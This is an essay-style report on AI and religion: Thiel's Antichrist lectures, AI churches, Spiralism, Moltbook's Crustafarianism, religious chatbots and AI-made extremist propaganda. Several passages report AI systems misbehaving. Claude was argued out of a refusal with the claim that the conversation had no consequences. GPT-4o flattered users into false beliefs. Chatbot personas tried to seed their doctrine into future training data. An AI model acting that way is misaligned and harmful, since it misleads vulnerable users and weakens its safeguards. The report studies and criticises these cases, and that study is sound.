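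Thiel set out the argument in four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025, hosted by the ACTS 17 Collective, a non-profit that promotes Christianity in the technology industry. The talks were off the record, according to Fortune's *Peter Thiel is delivering 4 private sold-out lectures at a club* (2025), but several news organisations obtained recordings. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) gives a detailed and fairly sympathetic account. Thiel lectured on the subject again in Paris in January 2026, Rome in March and Nashville in the autumn. He and his friend Sam Wolfe also wrote two essays for First Things, a conservative religious journal: *Voyages to the End of the World* in late 2025 and *The Pope and the Antichrist* in July 2026.

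### The argument and its "legionnaires"

Put together, the lectures, essays and interviews make an argument with four steps:

1. The Antichrist will rise by promising peace and safety.
2. Fear of a catastrophe, such as nuclear war or runaway AI, will persuade people to accept a world government that promises to prevent it.
3. Technology has stagnated almost everywhere except in computing. AI is therefore the main remaining source of growth, and a society without growth drifts towards tyranny.
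4. People who demand global controls on AI are helping to build the state that the Antichrist will rule, whether they mean to or not.

Thiel makes the charge against AI's critics in the lectures, and he makes the claim about stagnation mostly in interviews over the years. The two essays are about fear, peace and world government, and they mention AI only in passing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, writes that the second essay portrays the Antichrist as a technocrat who builds "harmonized regulatory regimes". This reasonably summarizes Thiel's wider views, but the essay is about Pope Benedict XVI and does not mention regulators.

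In the first San Francisco lecture, Thiel said that the Antichrist of the 21st century is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He added that it would be someone like the climate activist Greta Thunberg or the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, according to Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer*. In the second lecture he gave Thunberg and Yudkowsky a lesser role, calling them and the philosopher Nick Bostrom "legionnaires of the Antichrist" and saying that they argue for world government in order to stop science. As Lichtenberg explains the idea, legionnaires have no sinister intentions, but they campaign for treaties and moratoriums that a future tyrant could take over.

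Yudkowsky is an obvious choice because he has warned for two decades that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, and he wants an international treaty to halt its development, backed by force if necessary. Thiel once helped to fund his work. But Yudkowsky wants to stop one line of research and is enthusiastic about much other technology, so he is not a Luddite who wants to stop all science. The treaty he wants also would not merge the governments that signed it. Bostrom fits the charge a little better. In a 2019 paper he argued that if a future invention let small groups destroy civilisation, the world might need much stronger policing and global governance to survive. He presented the argument as conditional and discussed the danger of tyranny at length.

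### Paul, Solovyov and Girard

The slogan "peace and safety" comes from Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where he warns that sudden destruction will come upon people when they say these words (5:3). He doesn't mention the Antichrist there. Christians have usually taken the verse to mean that the day of the Lord will surprise people who think all is well. Yudkowsky doesn't fit that description, because he thinks things are going very badly.

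Thiel answers that the alarm comes first and the reassurance afterwards. He cites Matthew 24:6, where Jesus tells his followers not to be troubled by wars and rumours of wars, to support his view that the Antichrist will gain power by "talking about Armageddon non-stop". In Thiel's account, the Antichrist will then offer himself as the cure. The idea has some basis, since demagogues often work this way. But if warning of disaster and promising safety are both signs of the Antichrist, then nearly every politician shows them, as does anyone who warns audiences about the Antichrist and suggests how to resist him.

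In his second letter to the Thessalonians, Paul says that something is holding back the "man of sin". An essay from USC Dornsife notes that Paul never identifies it. Theologians call it the *katechon*, Greek for "restrainer". Thiel calls the United States the natural candidate for both restrainer and Antichrist, because it could lead the resistance to a one-world state or become one. He points to the tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions that Washington and its allies have built up since 2000. In transcripts reproduced in The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, he concedes that PayPal and Palantir have been partly "co-opted".

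His picture of a likeable Antichrist draws most on a short tale that the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov published in 1900. In it, a brilliant young humanitarian writes a book, *The Open Way to Universal Peace and Prosperity*, which seems to reconcile every school of opinion. He becomes ruler of the world and summons the churches to a council, where he offers Catholics a restored papacy, the Orthodox a great centre of theological learning and Protestants an institute for studying the Bible. Most of them accept. Elder John, who leads the few Orthodox believers who refused, then asks the ruler what he believes about Christ. The ruler can't answer, and his silence reveals that he is the Antichrist.

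The tale is a good warning against trusting a ruler just because he is kind and keeps the peace, but it does not support the idea that the Antichrist opposes technology. Solovyov's emperor relies on a wonder-worker named Apollonius, who has mastered the latest Western science and draws fire from the sky. The believers who resist the emperor do so by professing their faith, not by trying to slow invention.

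In their second essay, Thiel and Wolfe argue that Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times. They also think he saw something of Solovyov's Antichrist in Hans Küng, a Swiss theologian who wanted the world's religions to agree on a common ethic for the sake of peace. The first claim is supported by a 2015 letter in which Benedict wrote that the power of the Antichrist was expanding. VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts their reading, but Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) replies that Thiel misunderstands him. The suggestion about Küng rests on hints, as Thiel and Wolfe admit, and even if it is correct, we can learn little about a treaty on computer chips from a plan for dialogue among religions.

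Thiel takes his view of conflict from René Girard, the French thinker who mentored him at Stanford. Girard held that people learn what to want by copying one another, so they want the same things and fight over them. In his account, ancient societies stopped the fighting by uniting against a scapegoat, whom they killed or drove out. The Gospels show that the victim was innocent, and a society that has absorbed this can no longer make peace that way. Thiel concludes that growth matters enormously, because without it people will fight over what there is. A false saviour could also exploit the concern for victims that Christianity taught.

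Salmagundi's *From Philosophy to Power* doubts that Girard's ideas caused Thiel's politics, and other readers of Girard reach nearly opposite conclusions. One is the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced Thiel to Carl Schmitt's writing on the *katechon*. Palaver's *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025) rejects the idea that Christians need a political power to hold evil back, and a companion article argues that Girard thought sincere faith and practice were restraint enough. Thiel's own rhetoric also fits awkwardly with Girard's theory, because telling a worried audience that three named people serve the Antichrist is close to what Girard warned about.

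### Treaties and world government

The first essay traces a four-century argument about whether science will summon the Antichrist or suppress him, through Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, Jonathan Swift's *Gulliver's Travels*, the comic *Watchmen* and the manga *One Piece*. In *Watchmen*, a billionaire fakes an alien attack that kills millions of New Yorkers, and the terrified superpowers unite under a world government. Thiel and Wolfe find the same logic in real history. A 1946 propaganda film, *One World or None*, advocated worldwide control of atomic energy, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed that permanent peace required world government. In 1963 President Kennedy called for an international system that could settle disputes and allow countries to abolish their weapons. The essay answers "Neither" to the film's question, which it rephrases as "Antichrist or Armageddon?"

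But none of these appeals produced a world government. Washington and Moscow could not agree on international control of atomic energy, and both built thousands of warheads. Two months after Kennedy's speech they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 gave inspectors access to civilian nuclear plants. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, and North Korea left in 2003 and built a bomb. The chemical weapons treaty has gone furthest. Its inspectors have verified the destruction of every stockpile that members declared, yet those members still control their own armies, courts and taxes. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly broke it for years.

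Eight decades of fear about nuclear war have produced a patchwork of treaties, more often too weak than too strong. This is good evidence that arms control does not tend to grow into a world state.

Thiel could reply that AI is different, and he would have a point, because its developers use chips that also run hospitals and banks. If dangerous AI needs huge data centres, inspectors could watch those, as Zweibelson suggests, and leave everyone else alone. But if better software one day lets people build it on a home computer, an effective ban would need surveillance on a scale that ought to worry anyone. Campaigners for a ban should be able to say how much computing power dangerous AI will need, because how intrusive a treaty would have to be depends on it.

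Unrestrained AI could also produce a world state, the "singleton" that Zweibelson fears. Anyone who most fears a single global ruler has to weigh that risk against the risk that a treaty restraining AI would lead to one. Thiel has said he finds a future that depends on one technology and a handful of companies uncomfortably centralising, but he uses the word "legionnaires" only for people who want to restrain AI.

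### Growth without unrestrained AI

Thiel has complained for years that progress has slowed in everything except computing. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, he said that without AI "there's just nothing going on". He also guessed that AI would matter about as much as the internet did in the late 1990s, but wasn't sure this would be enough to end the stagnation.

That modest estimate weakens his case, which requires AI to be so important that slowing it would be disastrous, yet safe enough not to slow. If AI is only another internet, a delay of a few years would reduce growth somewhat but would hardly push the world into tyranny. If AI turns out to be far more powerful than he guessed, a delay would mean losing much more, but AI would also be more dangerous.

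Thiel also treats restraining AI as if it meant stopping it. Most proposals from churches and legislators would leave medical, scientific and commercial AI in use, and the strictest would forbid systems that nobody can yet control. Airlines and drug companies have grown for decades under heavy regulation. Regulation has worked less well in some other industries, and Thiel likes to cite nuclear power, where he says the rest of the world defers to American regulators. Safety rules did help to make new American reactors slow and expensive to build, which is a reason to write rules carefully and revise them when they fail.

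The link between growth and freedom is weaker than he supposes. China's economy grew very fast for about four decades under a one-party state. Japan has had slow growth since the early 1990s and is still a peaceful democracy. Long stagnation can make politics bitter, but other things evidently matter more.

### The replies in Rome

Thiel took the lectures to Rome in March 2026. *Peter Thiel brings his Antichrist lectures to Rome* (Bove, 2026) names the organisers as the Cluny Institute, housed within the Catholic University of America, and an Italian cultural association with far-right ties. After a public outcry, the Catholic universities initially associated with the event denied any official involvement, according to the National Catholic Reporter.

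The Jesuit writer Antonio Spadaro published the fullest answer, *Peter Thiel in Rome* (2026), which describes lectures that set two kinds of Christianity against each other. Thiel put the emperor Constantine, the old Latin liturgy, political order and stable wealth on the side of the *katechon*. On the other side he put "hyper-Christianity", represented by Mother Teresa, non-violence and liberation theology. He also gave rough probabilities for the future, with global war unlikely, a just peace somewhat more likely, and an "unjust peace", in which people accept the loss of their freedom, the most likely.

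Spadaro agrees with Thiel that peace can hide injustice, that technology could become an instrument of total control, and that biblical prophecy should be taken seriously. But he says Thiel's remedies would make the danger worse, because faster technology, fewer rules and rivalry among great powers would produce better surveillance tools and fewer ways to control them. This criticism should trouble even readers with no interest in theology, since a tyrant needs tools as well as institutions. Spadaro also says Thiel's theology leaves out the poor, prayer and Christ as a living presence.

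According to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel’s Antichrist Circus Smacked Down in Rome*, Paolo Benanti, the pope's adviser on AI, titled his essay "American Heresy: Should Peter Thiel Be Burned At The Stake?" Bove quotes him as calling Thiel "above all a political theologian" whose theories radicalise Western ideas of individuality, progress and competition. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (2026) adds that he compared Thiel's plan to a "theological regime change". In First Things, Thiel complained that a priest who had not attended the talk wondered whether to burn him for heresy, though he acknowledged that the priest meant a political heresy against the liberal consensus. Benanti isn't a neutral judge, because he had signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which by Thiel's reasoning makes him a legionnaire of the Antichrist.

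The theologian Douglas Farrow responds to the essays more directly in *Corrupting the Katechon*. He says the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" never appears in the Bible and has to be answered "both", because in Christian teaching the Antichrist brings about Armageddon and then perishes in it. He also denies that technology can summon or restrain the Antichrist, and he thinks Thiel and Wolfe have given the role of restrainer to the entrepreneur.

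For readers who don't accept the prophecy, Farrow's objection matters less than the vagueness of "Neither". Thiel and Wolfe hope for "new miracles, new technologies, and strange new possibilities", and in San Francisco Thiel declined to offer any "systematic formula" for resisting the Antichrist. He admits that AI and other inventions could be very dangerous, but he doesn't say which limits on AI would be acceptable.

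### Thiel's investments

Many critics notice how well the doctrine suits Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg writes that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like "the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". Palantir sells surveillance and data analysis to governments, Thiel has invested in many AI companies, and he complains in the lectures that it has become hard to hide one's money. Spadaro similarly argues that a fragmented and competitive world is an ideal market for surveillance systems.

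None of this shows that the argument is wrong. A tobacco company that denied the link between smoking and cancer was wrong because of the medical evidence, not because it sold tobacco. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere, noting that Thiel has studied Girard for a long time. But a speaker's interest in the outcome does give listeners a reason to check each premise and look for what the speaker leaves out. Thiel mainly leaves out the possibility that a surveillance company or an AI laboratory could serve the Antichrist at least as well as a regulator. Douthat raised that possibility with him about Palantir.

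In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, the Baptist writer Smiley (2026) applies Thiel's test to Thiel himself, who has immense wealth, political influence and technology that helps a state watch its citizens. The exercise is partly a joke, but it shows how many people the description fits. Thiel and Wolfe list Nero, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin D. Roosevelt among those whom earlier Christians suspected of being the Antichrist.

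Lichtenberg's most practical complaint is that the doctrine prevents debate. If an AI law is a step towards the Antichrist's empire, nobody can sensibly discuss whether it is a good law. Thiel would probably reply that he wants people to think for themselves, as he told his San Francisco audience. But a legislator who believed the doctrine would find it hard to compromise over the wording of a safety test. James Poulos fears that Christians who treat AI itself as the enemy in a holy war would find compromise just as hard.

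### Thiel against Pope Leo

In San Francisco, Thiel worried that Vice President Vance was "too close to the Pope" and hoped the two would disagree more often. *JD Vance's Top Donor Suggests Pope Leo XIV is Tool of Antichrist*, from the pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, interprets this as an attack on the pope. Reason, working from the recordings, describes a narrower fear of any fusion of church and state that could govern the world.

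Thiel criticized Pope Leo much more bluntly after Leo published his encyclical on AI. In the summer of 2026, he told the Aspen Ideas Festival that the pope was inadvertently working for the Chinese communists, according to Raw Story's *Billionaire Trump ally melts down in spat with pope* (2026). He reasoned that China's rulers won't listen to Leo, so the pope's appeal could slow down only the United States (Constantin, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Pope Leo’s call to regulate AI helps China*). In Nashville, he said that Leo needed something popular to distract people from the Church's child abuse scandals and "found it in AI" (Tuddenham, 2026, *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears*).

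Thiel's remark about abuse is an accusation about motive, and he offers no evidence for it. The Vatican's talks with technology companies began years before Leo became pope. The argument about China deserves a proper answer, because one-sided restraint could give a rival an advantage. Leo would presumably reply that he asks for international rules, though he cannot make Beijing accept them.

The argument about China is also hard to reconcile with the one about the Antichrist. Limits on AI cannot grow into a world government if China never accepts them, and they don't let China win the AI race if it does. Thiel can fear both outcomes, since nobody knows what China will do, but any evidence that makes one more likely makes the other less likely.

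Some of the people building AI now disagree with Thiel too. Tuddenham notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow how quickly its models gain new abilities, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed him. Thiel told his Nashville audience that effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good by careful calculation, had "brainwashed" many of the people who work on AI.

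### How far the claim has spread

Thiel has found an audience. Farrow says the first essay was the second most popular article in First Things in 2025. Motycka reports in *Peter Thiel Draws Hundreds Downtown for 'Antichrist' Lectures* that hundreds of people came to the opening night in Nashville. Joe Lonsdale, another co-founder of Palantir, defends him in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, but he has known Thiel for almost twenty-five years and shares some of his business interests, so his support is weak evidence that the idea has spread far.

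No church or denomination appears to have adopted the claim, and no organised movement has formed around it. The ACTS 17 Collective gave Thiel a platform, but this does not mean it adopted his views. His hosts in Nashville were a local news outlet and an organisation called Meriwether Academy, according to The Pamphleteer's event listing, *The Nashville Antichrist Lectures*. He spoke there in a Masonic hall. On the last night he called the city "arguably the global capital of Protestantism" and described the Catholic Church as a dubious ally, according to *The Global Capital of Protestantism* (Hale, 2026).

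That may have been an appeal for Protestant recruits, but some conservative Protestants found it alarming. In *Christian Nationalists Caught Getting ‘Antichrist’ Theology from Transhumanist Venture Capitalist*, Mefferd (2026) attacks pastors who, she says, went to hear Thiel. Her article is fiercely polemical, and attending a lecture doesn't prove agreement with it. The evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim have signed calls for a halt to superintelligence, which is the sort of demand Thiel warns against.

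## Groups that worship AI or use it to advance a faith

In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer on Google's self-driving cars, founded Way of the Future, a church for the worship of AI. Gizmodo quotes its purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead" based on artificial intelligence. Outside fiction, few people worship AI, and most of those who have appeared since 2015 had no church to join. Far more people use AI to advance an older faith, and a few of them are violent.

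### Way of the Future

Wendland (2022) summarises Levandowski's plan in *Dürfen Maschinen denken (können)?*, a talk at a German Catholic congress. Technically skilled people would build a deity and worship it, while making clear to it that people had made it and that the founders of its church expected some gratitude. Such worship is partly a precaution, since a superintelligence might treat its early friends well.

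The church attracted attention in 2017, when its founder, Levandowski, was also involved in a court case over trade secrets. He called himself Dean, but The Revealer's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* says the church existed only in "registered paperwork and article headlines". Official records show it was dissolved at the end of 2020, according to Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021). The church gave its last funds, more than $172,000, to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Meanwhile, a court sentenced Levandowski to 18 months in prison for stealing trade secrets from Google, and Donald Trump pardoned him.

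In November 2023 Levandowski announced a revival and told Bloomberg that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) and other accounts repeat the figure, but it comes from Levandowski. The University of Groningen's *Is AI a religion?*, a blog post by a scholar of lived religion, says the new version seems to have struggled to get started.

The worshippers may never have met, so their sincerity is hard to judge. Levandowski gave away the church's money, which counts against the suspicion that he founded it to get rich. He doesn't seem to have wanted power over outsiders either. According to CathNews' *Former Google engineer’s AI church* (2023), he wanted the revived church to help people understand AI and to give more of them a say in how it is used, aims that many of the clergy who want AI restrained would share.

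### Beliefs that form in long conversations

By March 2024 several machines could hold a convincing conversation about God, which none could do when Levandowski founded his church. Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, had two very long ones with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. He and Beth Singler, who studies religion and AI at the University of Zurich, analysed them in *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), one of the earliest careful accounts of how a chatbot comes to talk like a prophet.

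The first conversation ran to 43,000 words and was mainly about consciousness. Shanahan opened it by telling the model that nobody would see what it wrote if it whispered, and it replied in a whisper with a story about an AI that longs to speak freely while its makers watch. In the second, he had the model play a computer with godlike powers and called on Maitreya, the Buddha whom many Buddhists expect in a future age. The model announced that "the World Teacher has arrived". When the conversation turned to the annihilation of the self, it refused to go on, on the grounds that the subject might be dangerous to people. Shanahan persuaded it to continue by arguing that this instance of Claude would cease to exist when the conversation ended, so the discussion would have no consequences.

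Shanahan and Singler trace the model's imagery to the scriptures of established religions, the writings of newer movements, science fiction, obscure academic work and the posts of small online communities. They suggest thinking of the model as an actor playing a character who discusses its own consciousness. They also point out that the Claude of early 2024 did nothing between replies and carried nothing from one user's conversation into another's. If it wrote that it often thought about human history, it could not have been describing thoughts it had while the user was away.

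Shanahan knew what he was doing and did most of the steering, but in the spring of 2025 people who had no such plan began to report that their chatbots had woken up. The AI researcher Adele Lopez read hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and described the pattern that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*. Typically a user announces that ChatGPT has revealed a conscious self with a name. The two begin to post as a pair, or "dyad", and the AI soon writes nearly everything. Many of the posts concern "the Spiral", which seems to stand for the unity, self-awareness and growth of AI minds. Lopez named this quasi-religious ideology Spiralism. Some pairs also start a project, such as a forum, a manifesto, a campaign for AI rights, or the sharing of short texts that call up similar characters in other people's chatbots. In her March 2026 update, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, she estimates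 that about 30% do so.

She found almost nothing like this before January 2025 and a sudden surge at the start of April. She mainly suspects OpenAI's 27 March update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users then had. She also suspects a feature that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, though its official release came slightly too late to explain the surge. That feature also partly removed the isolation between conversations that Shanahan and Singler had described a few months before.

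The doctrine probably did not come from Spiralists' posts. Lopez got similar talk from a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, months before the surge, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026). Anthropic had also noticed that copies of its Claude Opus 4 model tended to drift into mysticism when left to talk to each other. Both findings fit Shanahan and Singler's view that the doctrine's elements were already in the human writing that models learn from. No one has yet explained why models from rival companies combine these elements in such similar ways. One clue is that models stray furthest from their usual character when users confide in them or question them about their identity, and much less when the subject is code.

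Estimates of the number of Spiralists are rough. Lopez had recorded 115 cases on Reddit when she guessed that the total was between 2,000 and tens of thousands, and she later suggested about 10,000 at one point in 2025. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then. Brinsa (2026), in *A Religion With No Church*, notes that many of the accounts drew little or no response. Rao, in *Spiralism is the new cult AI users are falling into*, calls Spiralism niche.

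Posting about the Spiral has since declined. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, brought it back for paying customers after an outcry, and retired it in February 2026. About half of the accounts Lopez was tracking stopped posting about the Spiral after the first withdrawal, and TechRepublic reports another sharp drop after the second. Roughly half of the accounts she first recorded were still active in the summer of 2026. Newer models can still produce the same kind of talk.

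Most of the human participants seem to be sincere. One man told other users that he had spent six months believing his AI might be conscious, until a newer model challenged the AI's claims. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied, "We were trying to please you." Lopez warns that this reply may also have been an attempt to please him. But she thinks the characters really care about the Spiral, because they discuss it so much with one another. This is weak evidence, because a language model continues whatever text it receives, so two models trading mystical messages will tend to produce more mysticism whether or not either cares about anything. Lopez also found a few characters who opposed Spiralism, and these seemed to mirror their users' opinions.

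Her word "parasitic" may also be too harsh for many of the people involved. Someone who campaigns for a machine they believe is suffering may be mistaken, but the motive is kind. She applies the word only to relationships that harm the user, but she thinks most of them do, because they reinforce false beliefs. Without interviews or a control group, that is hard to check. Some people have certainly been harmed. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected roughly 300 cases of delusions connected with chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Many of those people may never have heard of the Spiral. The same article also quotes a man who says the model talked him out of suicide.

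Some of the dyads publish plans for replacing the present civilisation. Lopez calls these attempts "very silly" and not especially realistic. In one exchange between two characters in a simple code, she found a doctrine that forbids lethal force, a social media posting schedule and a list of jobs for recruits. Many of the manifestos are explicitly meant to get Spiralism into the training data of future models. This is their most practical ambition, because AI companies train on text from the public internet, but a company that notices the material can filter it out.

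Gizmodo's *The Cult of the Chatbot Is Rising* quotes one Spiralist forum's welcome message, which describes a place "where language becomes ritual". Ordinary reliance on chatbots is much more common than ritual. In *The Guru in Your Pocket*, Shipley (2026) asks whether AI could begin a new kind of religious movement, and cites a Pew survey in which about one in ten American adults, and one in five of those under 30, used chatbots for emotional support or advice. Such use does not imply worship any more than confiding in a friend or doctor does, but the survey shows that a very large number of people now have the sort of private, personal conversations in which Spiralism began.

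### The lobster religion on Moltbook

On 28 January 2026 a social network called Moltbook opened for AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and carry out tasks. Humans could read it but were not supposed to post. Within four days it had 1.5 million registered accounts (Hyde, *Prophet bots*, 2026), and the agents appeared to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism. It had five tenets and a scripture, "The Book of Molt" (Fortune, 2026). Its theology compared consciousness to a lobster's moulting and promised a kind of afterlife through backups of the file that holds an agent's personality.

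The agents may not have done this by themselves, and few of them took part. Security researchers soon found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled all 1.5 million agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026), a study of 27,269 agents, counted 153 posts in the Crustafarian forum and 51 subscribers, or fewer than one agent in 500. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found more religious language elsewhere on the site, including clusters of posts built on phrases such as "holy completion, infinite context, eternal prompt, amen". It does not establish whether the agents converged on this style or their owners' instructions produced it.

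Owners certainly had the means to influence what their agents posted. Michigan Public (2026) describes how they can give an agent a personality before releasing it on the site, and a security flaw allowed people to post directly under any agent's name. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the activity was human. Agents normally woke up on a fixed schedule, every four hours or more, to read and perhaps post. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who keeps telling it to post will make those intervals less regular.

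Li measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. If the gaps average four hours and the standard deviation is one hour, the result is 0.25. Li treated agents that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence. Among the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, 15.3% scored as autonomous and 54.8% as under human influence. Li then traced six phenomena that had made headlines, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

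Timing is an imperfect sign of human involvement, because an owner can instruct an agent to preach and then leave it to do so on schedule, and a faulty computer can make an autonomous agent look erratic. Li also checked two other possible signs, the wording of the posts and the characteristics of the owners' Twitter accounts, and neither matched the timing. The best support for the method comes from a 44-hour site outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This suggests that the irregular agents had attentive owners, though such owners did not necessarily dictate every post.

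Crustafarianism also failed as a missionary faith. One post urged agents to carry the "Clawspel" to other websites and to watch for agents asking about memory, identity or purpose. *Mind Viruses* (2026) checked whether the call had spread by itself and found that other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts repeating its instructions for joining. Curious people probably did more to publicise it than the agents did.

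These creeds are weak evidence of sincere belief, because an agent with a whimsical personality file can write one in seconds and many owners were probably joking or experimenting. Some people also had money at stake, since one cryptocurrency rose 1,800% on excitement about machine sentience. Posts about overthrowing humanity alarmed many readers, but *Agents in the Wild* counted 13,644 posts friendly to humans and 646 hostile ones, and the hostile ones were often satire. Nothing in these studies suggests that the lobster religion was an attempt to govern anyone.

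### Evangelism, advice and religious rulings

Far more people use AI through a religion they already have. *Users turn to chatbots for spiritual guidance* (Ha, 2025) reports that an app called Bible Chat has passed 30 million downloads, and MIT (2026) reports that a "Jesus Christ" character on Character.AI has had more than 13 million conversations. Neither figure is a count of believers, since some people may download the app and never open it, and one person can have many conversations with the same character. Some of those who talk to the artificial Jesus are surely not sincere.

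Gloo, a company in Colorado, sells technology to churches. Pat Gelsinger, who ran the chipmaker Intel until late 2024, became Gloo's executive chairman and head of technology in 2025. He told the Guardian that his life's mission was to work on technology that would improve everyone's life and "hasten the coming of Christ's return".

Among evangelicals, the remark usually refers to spreading the gospel, though by itself it sounds like a plan to bring on the end of the world. In Matthew 24:14 Jesus says that the gospel will be preached to all nations before the end comes, and many missionaries conclude that they can bring the end nearer by reaching people who have never heard it. AI can help by translating scripture and answering questions in languages that few preachers speak. Gloo says it serves more than 140,000 religious and non-profit leaders, but that figure doesn't show how many people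 have converted.

Gloo also tests how well the leading chatbots support a Christian idea of human flourishing, and hopes that AI companies will take notice. It has some reason to complain. Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) describes studies in which chatbots encouraged people to discuss their problems with parents, teachers, friends and therapists, but not with a pastor, rabbi or imam. A company that publishes its tests and argues for its values is doing what religious publishers have always done. Its influence would be more troubling if it were secret, for example if someone asked a general-purpose chatbot about grief and got religious advice without knowing who had arranged it.

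Some of the most popular religious characters online hide that they are artificial. Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, looked through the Instagram page of Mun, a monk with millions of followers, and could not find a statement that he was artificial. In one video he recommended three days of coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back and hip pain. America Magazine describes him among other AI-made clergy who sell products or promote conspiracy theories. A man named Hani, who runs an artificial Buddhist monk, says he does not manipulate people emotionally as many similar pages do. He quoted a reporter $700 an hour for an interview, according to Columbia News Service's *Millions found comfort in a Buddhist monk but he was never real* (2026). KSL's *From 'BuddhaBot' to $1.99 chats with AI Jesus* reports that $49.99 a month buys 45 minutes with a video Jesus. The makers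 of these characters mostly seem to want money and attention. 404 Media's *Why Do Christians Love AI Slop?* describes a similar market for AI-made films of Bible stories, though their viewers know the footage isn't real.

Using AI in religious law raises a harder problem, because believers may feel bound by the result. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that clerics in Qom, the centre of Shi‘i learning in Iran, hoped AI would speed up their work. Mohammad Ghotbi, who ran a technology centre there, said that AI could not replace senior clerics but could help them issue a fatwa, or legal opinion, "in five hours instead of 50 days". Clerics rule Iran, so some of their opinions also influence politics.

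A cleric who signs a ruling remains responsible for it, much as Pope Leo wants a person to answer for every military decision. But if AI does nearly all the research, the cleric may be approving work he hasn't had time to check. The people who receive his rulings can't be relied on to catch the mistakes. *God says we are right!* (Fawzi, Ross and Magdy, 2026) cites a study in which Muslims said they distrusted AI on religious questions and preferred scholars, yet chose the AI's answers when they didn't know who had written them. The participants were poor at spotting serious flaws in those answers.

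Rabbi Gilah Langner is cautious for a different reason. According to eNCA's *Virtual Jesus?*, she argues that Jews need other Jews to work through the many interpretations in the Jewish legal tradition. Her objection would hold even if the machine never made a mistake, because in her view debating these interpretations is part of religious life, and a quick answer cuts the debate short.

### Sectarian and extremist propaganda

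People spread religious propaganda effectively before they had generative AI. Fawzi and colleagues analysed about 124 million tweets from 32,500 accounts that Twitter had linked to state influence campaigns in Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Turkey, and suspended between 2018 and 2021. The accounts regularly quoted the Quran and the sayings of Muhammad, and each country's choice of texts suited its politics. Iran's government is openly religious, but accounts linked to Egypt and the Emirates also quoted religious texts while opposing political Islam. One paired a saying about giving up what is doubtful with a slogan urging people to return to the embrace of the homeland.

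Quoting scripture is weak evidence that a religious movement is behind an online campaign, because a government can quote it as easily as a preacher can. A Saudi marketing company once ran the core of a network of more than 88,000 accounts. With AI, a much smaller team could now write as many messages with more variety.

Some of the best evidence of reach comes from India. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, collected 1,326 AI-made images and videos that attacked Muslims, posted by 297 accounts between May 2023 and May 2025. It counted about 27 million engagements with them. Many of the images promoted a Hindu nationalist story in which Muslims are invaders or seducers. The figure shows that such material finds an audience, but an engagement can be a glance or an angry reply, and the researchers chose accounts already known for this kind of content.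 The figure doesn't show how many viewers changed their minds, or whether hand-drawn cartoons would have been less effective.

Supporters of Islamic State began circulating news bulletins with AI-generated presenters in 2024, soon after the group's attack on a concert hall near Moscow. The format makes a scattered movement look like a broadcaster. Researchers have documented these videos much better than their effects, and no reliable figure exists for how many people they have recruited. Islamic State wants to rule, and once governed millions of people in Iraq and Syria. It took that territory with fighters and weapons before generative AI existed, and it already had a skilled media operation. For now, AI seems to save its supporters time and money rather than give them a new way to gain power.

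### Aum Shinrikyo and the biology evidence

Specialists in catastrophic risk worry more about a sect using AI to kill on a vast scale than about videos. Their real-life example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious movement led by Shoko Asahara. On 20 March 1995, the group released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Asahara had prophesied a final war that his followers would survive, and the group hoped to replace the Japanese government.

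Most terrorists want an audience, a territory or a concession, and killing everyone would defeat their purpose. Aum's beliefs removed that restraint, and the group also had great wealth and trained scientists. It also tried to develop biological weapons, but as far as investigators could establish, these harmed nobody. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 study and stressed the importance of practical know-how that people gain only through repeated practice. Risk analysts therefore ask whether a patient AI tutor could supply the know-how that Aum lacked.

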